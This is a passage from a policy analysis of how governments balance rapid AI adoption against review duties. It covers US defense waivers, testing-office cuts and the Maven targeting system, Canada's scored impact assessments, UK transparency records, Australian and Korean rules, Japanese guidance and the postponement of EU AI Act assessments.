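Section 1533 comes closest to the civilian minimum practices. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires standards for performance, documentation, testing and ethics, and the level of assessment depends on the risk of the use. But the assessment method is due about a year and a half after Hegseth set his 30-day target. Under that target, a model released in July 2026 could enter service in August, and the department could replace it several times before the first required assessments are due.

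The section covers only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year and a link to an important information system. It could easily cover a chat tool for office staff but would not cover a targeting tool used by 40 analysts. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. Congress also left the department to set the performance standards. This may keep the rules from quickly going out of date, but it also lets the department decide how strict they are.

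Section 1513 requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing security risks. Hegseth's statement about imperfect alignment suggests that he had already decided in favor of speed. According to Lawfare, other sections require intelligence agencies to track the safety and lawfulness of their AI and to set testing standards based on risk.

The department may have done little of this. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had not established the isolated test environment, the assessment team or a governance body that Congress had authorized, although all three deadlines had passed. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the committee on advanced AI by June 30, but noted that the department did not have to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth to ask for a briefing on plans for that committee. He suggested competition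 with China as a focus, so the letter was not mainly about waivers or testing.

The president has also ordered some assurance work. In the June memorandum, he told defense and intelligence officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. He also asked for two things within 90 days, an update to the autonomous weapons policy and rules on AI in national security systems that follow OMB's civilian memorandum as closely as appropriate. Kane and Chaudhry argue that no office has clear responsibility for assurance and that the work has no dedicated money. They also describe the memorandum as requiring deployment of new models within a month, but the published text only says "without delay". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the president of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

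Congress may add further checks in the defense act for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes subcommittee proposals that also combine adoption with review: a program to report AI incidents, a framework for deploying models rapidly, and new testing rules for AI that influences the use of force. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The two bills were still separate in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

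### Cuts to the testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether military systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth sharply reduced this office and gave it seven days to make the change. Kane and Chaudhry report that it lost roughly half its staff. Steckler puts the loss at nearly 74 percent of staff and 80 percent of the budget. The staff figures may differ because only one of them includes contractors.

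The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The military services can still test those programs themselves, but without an outside check on services that want the equipment. The statutory duty to test also becomes harder to fulfill well because the office, with half the staff, has about half the hours for reviews.

Hegseth made the cut seven months before he set the AI targets, so the targets cannot have caused it. He may have made both decisions because he thought the department moved too slowly. The unit that writes the department's rules for responsible AI began to develop clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026, but then it also lost staff to a resignation program and an order to return to the office, neither of which had much to do with AI policy.

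### The case for speed

The department's main argument is that delay also harms people. If a drone that can resist jamming arrives a year late, soldiers spend that year using a worse one. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board, put the argument in terms of competition: "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

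Hegseth wants testing to continue as "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try a tool, report problems within days and quickly receive a better version. Ukraine has shown that this can work. It cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That policy is reasonable for a cheap drone with a human pilot. It works less well for software that proposes targets, because users may not find out about a mistake until after a strike, if at all.

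Long reviews do not guarantee a good result either. The Navy awarded a contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 but did not clear it for operations until 2019. It decided to retire the aircraft in 2024, after accidents had grounded the fleet for months. Some current reviews are also redundant. Courtney gives the example of software that predicts engine repairs. If the Air Force certified it, the Navy would start its own review from the beginning and would not have to consider the Air Force's evidence. A board that removed such duplication could save months with little loss of safety.

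CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that worries about military AI too often delay its wider use, because human oversight and accountability rules already guard against catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends on whether those rules still work with fewer staff and faster decisions.

### The case for keeping the checks

Most of the critics accept that some barriers had to be removed. Kane and Chaudhry, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group for AI safety, call removing them "long overdue". But they object that waiving a requirement doesn't supply engineers, test data or computing power. Testing can also help adoption, because commanders may refuse to use a model if the department doesn't know how it fails. Steckler describes a warship captain who delayed an AI update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because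 he was unsure about using the system in combat.

The critics' best evidence concerns Maven, Palantir's targeting system. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The system has changed a great deal since, but outsiders can't tell whether the gap has closed without newer independent results. Intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 50 people checked those decisions, each would have three minutes per target.

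Field testing can also miss problems that an enemy later exposes. The department bought Switchblade drones fairly quickly under the Replicator program, and Steckler attributes their poor performance against jamming on the battlefield in Ukraine to limits in the first tests. However, more testing does not remove every such risk. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, even though the Patriot had been tested for decades. Its operators had learned to trust its automatic mode too much.

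Critics also object on legal and contractual grounds that Hegseth presented oversight and speed as a direct trade-off and let program managers negotiate away oversight that had been the default. He ordered contracts to allow "any lawful use" of an AI model, which moves the job of preventing misuse from the vendor to the government. He also made a model's "objectivity" a main purchasing criterion without giving contracting officers a way to judge it, though he told the Chief Digital and AI Office to write benchmarks within 90 days. The department is losing experienced purchasing staff through retirements and buyouts, so it may lack the people to use its wider discretion well. An opinion article in The Nation predicts that the haste will produce flawed weapons and less accountability.

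In one dispute over vendor restrictions, Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on access for all lawful purposes. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled in August 2026 that the department had acted illegally, but an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Removing such limits makes the department's own review more important, whether or not companies should be allowed to set them.

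### The Minab school strike

In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Kane and Chaudhry report 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Steckler reports that more than 175 children and teachers were killed. In August, Steckler said the strike was under formal investigation.

US forces relied heavily on AI in this campaign, using Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That does not establish that Maven or Claude selected the school. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the Maven program can tell how many of its identifications during the campaign were correct. They strongly criticize the department's testing but conclude that the evidence so far on the school points to wider failures in US targeting, such as old intelligence and disconnected databases,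 rather than a discrete AI error.

To blame the deaths on weakened review, investigators would have to show that an AI output contributed to the choice of target, that the department had waived or shortened a check on that system or lost the staff to carry it out, and that the missing check would likely have caught the error. The public evidence does not settle any of these points. On the third, a test of how well Maven recognizes buildings might not reveal that a database still listed a school as a military site. A test of the whole targeting process, including the age of its data, would be more likely to reveal it.

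The timing is also a reason for caution. The department had been developing Maven since 2017, and Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board only seven weeks before the war. The testing office had lost its staff nine months earlier, so that cut could more plausibly have influenced the strike, but nobody has publicly linked the two.

### What the public cannot check

The Defense Department is exempt from the AI inventory, so researchers cannot follow a targeting tool from year to year or count how many tools lost a risk label, as Das and colleagues did for civilian agencies. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an enemy could use a public list to learn which systems to deceive. But the exemption also covers ordinary office software, which a civilian agency would usually list.

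Waivers are equally hard to track. Hegseth did not require the Barrier Removal Board to publish how many it grants or why, so it may have granted some that the public does not know about. Congress receives unclassified notices of autonomous weapons waivers, with a classified annex if necessary, but the law does not require anyone to publish them. Outside researchers therefore know much more about the pressure on the department's reviewers than about how those reviewers have responded.

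The incident reports proposed in the House bill could supply some of the missing evidence. According to MeriTalk, the reporting program would cover problems in developing, testing, buying or using AI. If the reports also recorded which checks a system had passed or skipped, congressional staff could compare the failure rates of fully tested systems and those that skipped checks under a waiver. They would need to compare similar tools, because the board may grant waivers mainly for the most urgent and difficult ones.

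## How Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia pursue both goals

In March 2025 the Canadian government told its departments to consider AI before defaulting to ordinary software or extra staff. In June it updated its rules for reviewing automated decisions and kept a scored risk assessment that departments must publish. In the United States the push for adoption came with a cut in written safeguards, but Canada's example shows that it does not have to. The United Kingdom and Australia also want their departments to adopt AI and follow written safeguards. In all three countries auditors or researchers have checked part of what departments did.

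### Canada's instruction to "think AI"

The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* requires each department to write its own AI strategy and to identify three areas, programs or services with problems that AI has a high potential to solve. This numerical target counts ideas rather than systems in use, so a department can meet it without rushing a test. Officials may feel more pressure from the link to funding, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, lists "think AI" as part of all planning and funding requests.

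In the strategy, the government also promised to review rules that create "unnecessary obstacles to AI adoption". But it did not want departments to adopt AI "at all costs", and it planned an ethics review board to evaluate higher-risk projects at key stages. A new center of expertise would monitor both adoption and compliance with policy. The multitask model suggests that departments will feel more pressure from the adoption figures than from the compliance monitoring. About 30 percent of the government's digital jobs were vacant when it wrote the strategy, and that shortage probably limits review as well as adoption.

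### How Canada scores a system

Canada's main review duty comes from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which is the staff of the ministerial committee that oversees government spending and administration. The directive took effect in 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. It covers any system in live use that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

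This scope is wider than the American one because it covers systems that only assist a human decision-maker, even if their output is not a principal basis for the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" as an example of a decision the rules cover. A Canadian benefits agency would therefore almost certainly have to assess the fraud-ranking tool.

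The assessment is a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated in May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about the data and the effects on people carry 107 of the risk points, while those about the algorithm carry 15. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, then

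final score = R, if M is less than 80 percent of 77

final score = 0.85 × R, if M is 80 percent of 77 or more

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels. If the fraud-ranking tool gets 90 risk points, or 53 percent, it falls in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd takes it past the 80 percent mark, which lowers its score to 76.5, or 45 percent, and moves it down to Level II. The discount gives departments a reason to add safeguards, but it changes the level only for systems not far above a boundary. A system with the maximum risk score would remain at Level IV whatever its safeguards.

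The guidance also tells staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, a team that never asked its vendor how the model works could get a lower score than a team that asked and got a worrying answer.

Before the 2025 update, the directive attached these requirements to the four levels:

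| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | A human | A human |
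| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Some duties applied at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results, taking legal advice and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

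Riskier systems need approval from higher in the hierarchy, and ministers must approve a Level IV system. In the example, the one-point change would have put the fraud-ranking tool at Level II, where it would have needed neither a human final decision nor the approval of the department's head. OMB instead encourages American agencies to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level of the hierarchy.

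### Who checks the Canadian assessments

The senior official in charge of the program, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment, so the scoring falls to someone with a stake in the system. From Level II upward, the department must also consult a peer reviewer and publish the review or a summary, so outsiders can see at least some of the objections.

In Canada, one central office both promotes AI adoption and oversees it. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, part of the Treasury Board Secretariat, maintains the questionnaire and oversees departments' compliance. Its head, Dominic Rochon, also co-signed the foreword to the adoption strategy, and he told a committee of the Senate of Canada (2026) about policies to "promote effective and responsible adoption". *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025) presents the strategy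 and the directive together as this office's work. In the United States, each agency's Chief AI Officer has both roles.

The 2024 text of the directive let the Treasury Board take any measure it found appropriate under the Financial Administration Act when a department did not comply. It set no fixed penalty and did not expressly require departments to stop using a system that lacked an assessment. OMB, by contrast, requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that fails the minimum practices.

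In its 2024 review, the secretariat proposed that before a system launches, a senior official sign a summary of how it meets the directive and send it to the secretariat, which would publish an annual overview. Departments would also record complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system. The May 2026 guidance cites a reporting subsection by the number it had in the proposal, so the requirement for a signed summary is probably now in force. The secretariat also proposed removing the requirement to release source code, because it applied to no other government software.

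### Published assessments and registered systems

The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published Canadian assessments in August 2024. In November 2025 the government released its first AI register, with more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Researchers who analyzed it found 409 entries. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5 percent, but this is not a compliance rate, for several reasons:

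- The counts are 15 months apart.
- The directive covers systems in live use. Only 39 percent of the register's entries, or about 160, were in production, while 44 percent were still in development.
- Many registered tools translate text or answer employees' questions and play no part in decisions about clients.
- Some systems predate the directive's April 2020 starting point.
- The directive also covers automated systems that do not use AI, so some assessments may concern systems that do not belong in the register.

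Government employees are the only users of 86 percent of registered systems, but they use many of these systems to make decisions about other people, so the comparison should not exclude them all. Canada's border agency, for example, has a search tool that flags high-risk travelers and goods for its officers. To calculate a proper compliance rate, someone would have to identify the live systems that support decisions about clients and then look for an assessment of each.

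The available evidence suggests that assessments are missing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a register of automated tools, kept at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4 percent of 303 tools, or about 12, had a public government assessment. The directive may not apply to all 303, however. Scassa also noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the assessments meant for the government's open data portal were there. Departments may have reviewed other systems without publishing the assessments, which would still break the duty to publish.

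Das and colleagues read all 409 register entries to see how departments described the data, the uncertainty in the results, staff training and the role of human judgment. About a quarter of the entries did not specify their data. Many described gains in speed without mentioning possible errors, and few explained how staff learned to interpret the output. The border agency's search tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other registered system, but its entry includes almost nothing about how officers check a match. The researchers found no entry named Chinook, a widely criticized tool for processing visa applications.

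These gaps are in the descriptions, so an officer may have had thorough training that the entry leaves out. The study relied on interpretation, and the researchers did not calculate how often independent readers agreed. The register was also an early version, which officials had assembled from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to Parliament and requests for information, and not all entries were complete (Government of Canada, 2025). The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* sets the end of 2026 as the deadline for a second version, and reported "substantial progress" in June.

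The 2025 adoption strategy cannot have caused the low number of assessments in 2024, whatever the true compliance rate is. By then, the directive had applied to new systems for more than four years.

### The United Kingdom's transparency records

Britain's instruction to adopt AI is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote it for the government, and ministers endorsed it the day it was published. Its 50 recommendations include advice to public bodies to "scan, pilot, scale", meaning they should look for promising uses, try them quickly, and expand the ones that work. The pilot stage should produce evidence of whether a tool is useful, but it does not by itself require anyone to check whom the tool might harm.

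The UK has no single AI impact assessment like Canada's. Data protection law requires an assessment when using personal data is likely to create a high risk, and equality law applies to AI as it does to other government work. The main duty specific to algorithms is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for central departments in February 2024. A department must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The phrase "significantly influences" resembles the wording that Young used in 2024 and Vought dropped. The fraud-ranking tool would meet this test, though a department could withhold details that might help fraudsters.

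The standard requires departments to describe a tool, which can expose a missing check, but a department could still publish a complete record of a poorly tested system. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and carries no specific penalty, so compliance depends mostly on pressure from the center of government and Parliament.

In March 2024, before the action plan existed, Parliament's auditor, the National Audit Office, reported on a survey of 87 government bodies. In the survey, 37 percent had deployed AI and 70 percent were piloting or planning uses. At the time, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) split responsibility for AI in the public sector. In early 2025 the government brought its central digital teams together in DSIT. The department now contains both the team that maintains the transparency standard and the Incubator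 for AI, which builds tools for public services.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, found in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 transparency records by January, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. It warned that slow progress could damage public trust. It was also worried about old computer systems, poor data and a shortage of digital skills. American officials named similar obstacles to adoption.

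The number of records has since quadrupled, reaching 133 by mid-2026 according to Das and Guha (2026) in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. Departments had filled in nearly all of the fields that the researchers compared. A strong push for adoption during this period did not stop departments from disclosing more, and it may have contributed to the increase, since more tools mean more records.

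Calculating a compliance rate from the 133 records requires knowing how many tools need a record. Das and Guha compared the British records with 135 British entries in a European database of public-sector technology and could confirm only six matches. Some of the other entries may concern local councils, abandoned pilots or tools outside the standard, and the comparison may have missed tools listed under different names. The low overlap is still a reason not to treat the official records as a full list of the government's AI.

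### Australia's two officials

Australia published its plan for AI in the public service in November 2025. It calls for training, a shared government chat tool and a Chief AI Officer in each agency to lead adoption. In December a revised policy for the responsible use of AI took effect. It requires agencies to assess the impact of each AI use within its scope, name an owner for it and keep an internal register. The new duties start in stages from 2026.

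Australian agencies already had an accountable official, who answers for how they carry out the government's AI policy. Australia, unlike the United States, therefore separates the official who promotes AI from the one accountable for its responsible use. The separation is incomplete because the policy also concerns adoption. It also depends on agencies appointing different people to the two roles, which may be difficult for a small agency with few AI specialists.

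The impact assessments are too new to judge by their results, but an earlier audit shows why Australia might want them. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office found the tax office's governance of AI only "partly effective". Most of the 43 AI models the tax office was using in May 2024 had no completed data ethics assessment. As in Canada, the problem predated the government's main AI adoption plan.

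There is more evidence about transparency. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish a statement about their approach to AI and update it at least once a year. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes a study of these statements by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a research center. The researchers first searched the internet as a member of the public might, then worked through official lists of agencies. They found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover.

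These 30 cases may not all be violations, because the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considers some of the bodies out of scope. The researchers also found "several instances of outright non-compliance" among the statements that did exist, because some agencies that used AI had left out required information. Very few statements had the clear, direct link that the Digital Transformation Agency recommends. The researchers suggested putting all the statements in one place, listing exactly which bodies the policy binds, and considering what should happen to those that do not comply.

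The public also learns little about a particular tool from a single statement. An agency could describe its general approach without mentioning that it ranks benefit claims by their likelihood of fraud. The government has a library of AI uses, but Das and Guha had to leave it out of their comparison because only people with a special membership can see it. Outside help with oversight has also shrunk. According to Johnson, the government spent almost $200,000 looking for experts to sit on an AI advisory body, then scrapped the body a few months after announcing it.

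### Which differences matter

The three designs compare as follows.

| | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption instruction | Each department identifies three areas for AI and considers it in funding requests | "Scan, pilot, scale" | Each agency appoints a Chief AI Officer |
| AI-specific review duty | Scored impact assessment of automated decisions | Transparency record | Impact assessment, phased in from 2026 |
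| Promotion and oversight | Combined in one central office | Combined in one central department | Separate posts in each agency |
| Required publication | Each assessment, and a peer review or summary from Level II | A record of each tool in scope | One statement per agency |
| Non-compliance | Any appropriate measure under financial law | No specific penalty | No specific penalty |
| Measured compliance | 22 assessments published by August 2024; number required unknown | 133 records by mid-2026; number required unknown | No statement found for 30 bodies, some of them out of scope |

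There is no evidence from outcomes that separating the roles improves review. Australia separates them most clearly, but the studies of its transparency statements and its tax office cover a period before agencies had Chief AI Officers under the new plan. Canada and Britain combine the roles centrally. Both had early shortages of published records, but these could have had many other causes, including weak follow-up and a lack of staff. Carrigan's work on American regulators also gives reason not to assume that separate offices will do better.

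There is more evidence on publication duties, though it concerns disclosure rather than safety. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found that fewer than one in five of the 135 countries they studied require disclosure of the government's own algorithms. Britain made its disclosure standard mandatory in early 2024, but most of the records appeared only after parliamentary criticism and more work by the central digital team. The timing suggests that a mandate needs active follow-up, though it does not show which form of pressure worked. Short forms may also be easier to complete. Das and Guha found that US agencies had filled in an average of 55 percent of the fields in a much more detailed inventory.

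These studies do not show whether disclosure has improved the tools, because none compared error rates, wrongful refusals or successful appeals before and after a department published a record. Publication does make outside checks possible. Researchers used public records to identify vague entries in Canada and missing statements in Australia, but they could not examine Australia's internal list of uses.

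The effect of penalties is unknown. Canada has the broadest stated powers and still seems to have missing assessments, which suggests that a power to punish achieves little if departments don't expect anyone to use it. The Australian researchers' call for consequences is reasonable, but no agency there has worked under a system of penalties long enough to test it. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where Veterans Affairs filled in its missing inventory answers around the stop-use deadline of April 2026.

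Australia could soon provide a better test of separating the two roles. Some agencies will probably appoint a different person to each post, while others may give both posts to one person. Once the impact assessments are under way, the Digital Transformation Agency could have outside experts grade a sample of assessments from each group without knowing which agency wrote them. It would need to compare agencies of similar size, because small agencies are more likely both to combine the posts and to lack expert staff.

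## Adoption drives and review duties in South Korea, Japan, the European Union and China

On August 28, 2026, South Korea began requiring its public bodies to assess how a new AI service might affect people's basic rights before they introduce it. Eleven days later, the government announced promotion points and cash for civil servants who use AI. The government had not yet published its guideline for carrying out the assessments.

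South Korea and the European Union require AI reviews by statute, while Canada, Britain and Australia require them mostly through government policy. EU lawmakers have postponed their requirement until December 2027. Japan and China promote AI adoption through national law or strategy, but rely mainly on guidance for reviews.

### Korea's preference for AI products

The AI Basic Act, the older of Korea's two main laws, took effect on January 22, 2026 and applies to the whole economy. It defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, shows that these areas include public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service.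 The fraud-ranking tool would probably count as high-impact, though an agency could argue that choosing which files to open is not yet a decision about the claimant.

Article 35 assigns the impact assessment to companies that offer high-impact AI. The Korean text only calls for companies to make an effort to carry it out, although *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as an obligation. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to assessed products. This is only a preference, so a benefits agency may still buy an unassessed ranking tool, for example if no other product works with its records.

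In December 2025 the National Assembly added a purchasing preference for AI. According to Digital Today, public bodies must give AI products and services "priority consideration" when they buy for their work. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives July 21, 2026 as the date for this provision. A product qualifies if an AI industry association confirms it after a technical review, or if the science ministry designates it.

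The two preferences can conflict in practice. If the agency is choosing between conventional software and an unassessed AI tool, the new preference favors the AI tool. The older preference does not apply, because it only favors assessed AI products over unassessed ones.

The amendment also protects officials who buy and use AI from having to compensate their institution for losses caused by a purchase, unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. A good argument for this protection is that officials who might have to pay for a failed purchase have little reason to try anything new. But it also removes a personal reason to check a tool carefully. Skipping an obvious test might still be gross negligence, so officials may do only enough review to defend themselves.

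The Ministry of Science and ICT announced in November 2025 that it would not impose fines under the act for at least a year. This grace period probably has little effect on impact assessments, because the act as originally passed does not allow fines for failing to carry one out. It allows them for failures such as not telling users that they are dealing with AI, or ignoring an order to correct a violation. Jinbonet (2025), a Korean digital rights group, criticized the act for exempting defense and national security systems and for giving too few remedies to the people whom AI affects.

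### Korea's assessment duty for public bodies

The second law deals with government directly. Parliament approved it in January 2026 to speed up public-sector adoption while ensuring safety and trustworthiness, according to MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use* (2026). It lets agencies share AI infrastructure and makes a public body responsible for any decision in which it uses AI. The public body must also assess the effects on basic rights, a task the AI Basic Act leaves to companies.

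The exemptions are broad. According to a newspaper report, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?* (2026), a public body may skip the assessment for national security and other highly confidential work, and for matters that are simple, repetitive or minor. The head of the body decides whether an exemption applies and must consult the interior minister, but is not bound by the outcome. A benefits agency could call its ranking tool simple and repetitive because the tool runs the same calculation on every claim, even though a high score can lead to an investigation.

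The National Assembly Research Service, which advises Korean lawmakers, criticized the breadth of the exemptions, according to 이 (2026), in *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정…책임은 누가 지나*. The service also found that the law concentrates on checks before deployment and does too little to catch errors and bias that appear later. Its researcher, Kim In-tae, wanted people to have clear procedures for demanding an explanation, objecting to a decision and asking a human to reconsider it. Even after the 2025 cuts, the American minimum practices as written are stronger on these points because they include monitoring and, when appropriate, an appeal.

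Korea's privacy rules fill part of the gap. In September 2025 the privacy regulator added AI criteria to the privacy impact assessments of public institutions. One of the two new areas is the operation and management of AI, according to MLex's *South Korea adds AI-specific privacy checks to impact assessments for public institutions* (2025). A privacy assessment can establish whether the agency may lawfully use claimants' data, but it might not show how often the ranking tool flags innocent people.

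The interior ministry promised to issue its guideline on the new AI assessments by December 2026, according to 한 (2026), *정부 AI·데이터 정책 한데 모은다…범정부 협력체계 본격 가동*. The duty to conduct the assessments had applied since August 28, so agencies could wait up to about four months for official instructions. The ministry also runs much of the adoption program, and agencies consult it before they skip an assessment. Inside each agency, an official at director-general level oversees both AI-based administration and AI risk. In ministries, this official ranks below the Chief AI Officer, who is a vice minister, according to the national action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). To stop a project, the official may have to persuade someone more senior whose job is to promote AI.

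### Rewards for Korean civil servants

South Korea plans to reward individual civil servants for adopting AI, as in the multitask model, while most governments rely on budgets and political attention. The rewards support a goal of training 20,000 "AI Champions" by 2030, according to Yoon (2026), in *Korea offers incentives to expand AI across government*. These in-house specialists, who use AI to solve administrative problems, would make up about 2 percent of the staff of administrative bodies and public institutions.

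Many of these employees will build tools themselves. A government platform that opened in July lets them create prototypes by describing what they want to an AI coding tool. By early September, 2,073 had registered as developers. They had registered 770 projects and made 376 of them available to other agencies. Most are probably harmless office aids, but sharing makes review harder. A tool that sorts complaints in one city may affect people differently when another agency uses it to decide whose complaint to answer first, and the second agency would have to notice the difference and assess the new use. Its staff will have less reason to do that than to adopt the tool, unless careful testing also earns promotion points.

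The assessment duty is too recent for useful compliance figures. Das and Guha searched for national AI registers in June and July 2026 and found sources in 17 countries, but none in South Korea or Japan. They may have missed a register with an unusual name. Without a list of the tools agencies use, outsiders cannot calculate how many of them have an assessment.

### Japan's advice on risky uses

Japan passed its AI promotion act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (Government of Japan, 2025), in spring 2025. Its chapters cover general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters, but none covers penalties. For government bodies, the act mainly encourages adoption. Under Article 4, the state is to promote the active use of AI in its own administration to make the work more efficient. The act does not require a risk assessment for each use.

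Japan's checks come from guidance on buying and using generative AI, issued in May 2025 by the Digital Agency, which is in charge of the government's digital systems. Each ministry has a Chief AI Officer. Staff who plan a project fill in a form to judge whether the use could be high-risk. The form covers who will use the system, what kind of work it supports, how it handles confidential or personal information, and whether an official checks the output before anyone relies on it. If the use looks high-risk, the ministry reports it to a board of outside experts, which advises on how to proceed.

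The Japanese board is further from the project than the independent reviewer in an American agency, who may work in the same building as the tool's sponsor. It can also compare similar proposals from several ministries. But it only advises, and the ministry decides. Staff also fill in the form themselves, so the board may never see a risky project whose sponsors judged it harmless. The guidance covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to a conventional statistical model that ranks benefit claims.

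Japan's approach is reasonably designed, but its results are unknown. To judge how well it works, outsiders would need to know how many projects ministries referred to the board, how often it raised serious concerns, and what the ministries then changed. The guidance does not contain this information.

### The European duty to assess fundamental rights

The EU's AI Act contains a stricter duty in *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024). Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy most kinds of high-risk AI. The duty does not cover AI in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply.

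The assessment describes how the body will use the system, for how long and how often. It also covers which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must then notify the national authority that supervises AI on the market. This tells the authority that the body intends to use the system, but the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment.

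The fraud-ranking tool would probably need an assessment, because the act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that helps authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A supplier can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, and must document that argument before selling the system. But this exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and scoring claimants by their likelihood of fraud is usually profiling. American agencies have often argued that a human makes the final decision, but that argument would help much less in Europe.

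The European Commission has been promoting adoption at the same time. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages an "AI first" policy, in which organizations consider using AI whenever they make strategic decisions, while weighing the risks. This policy resembles Canada's instruction to consider AI before ordinary software. The strategy does not bind national authorities or give them a quota.

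### The postponement of the European rules

The assessment duty was supposed to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the date. The regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues.

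| High-risk AI | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including the assessment by public bodies | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Existing systems that public authorities use | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

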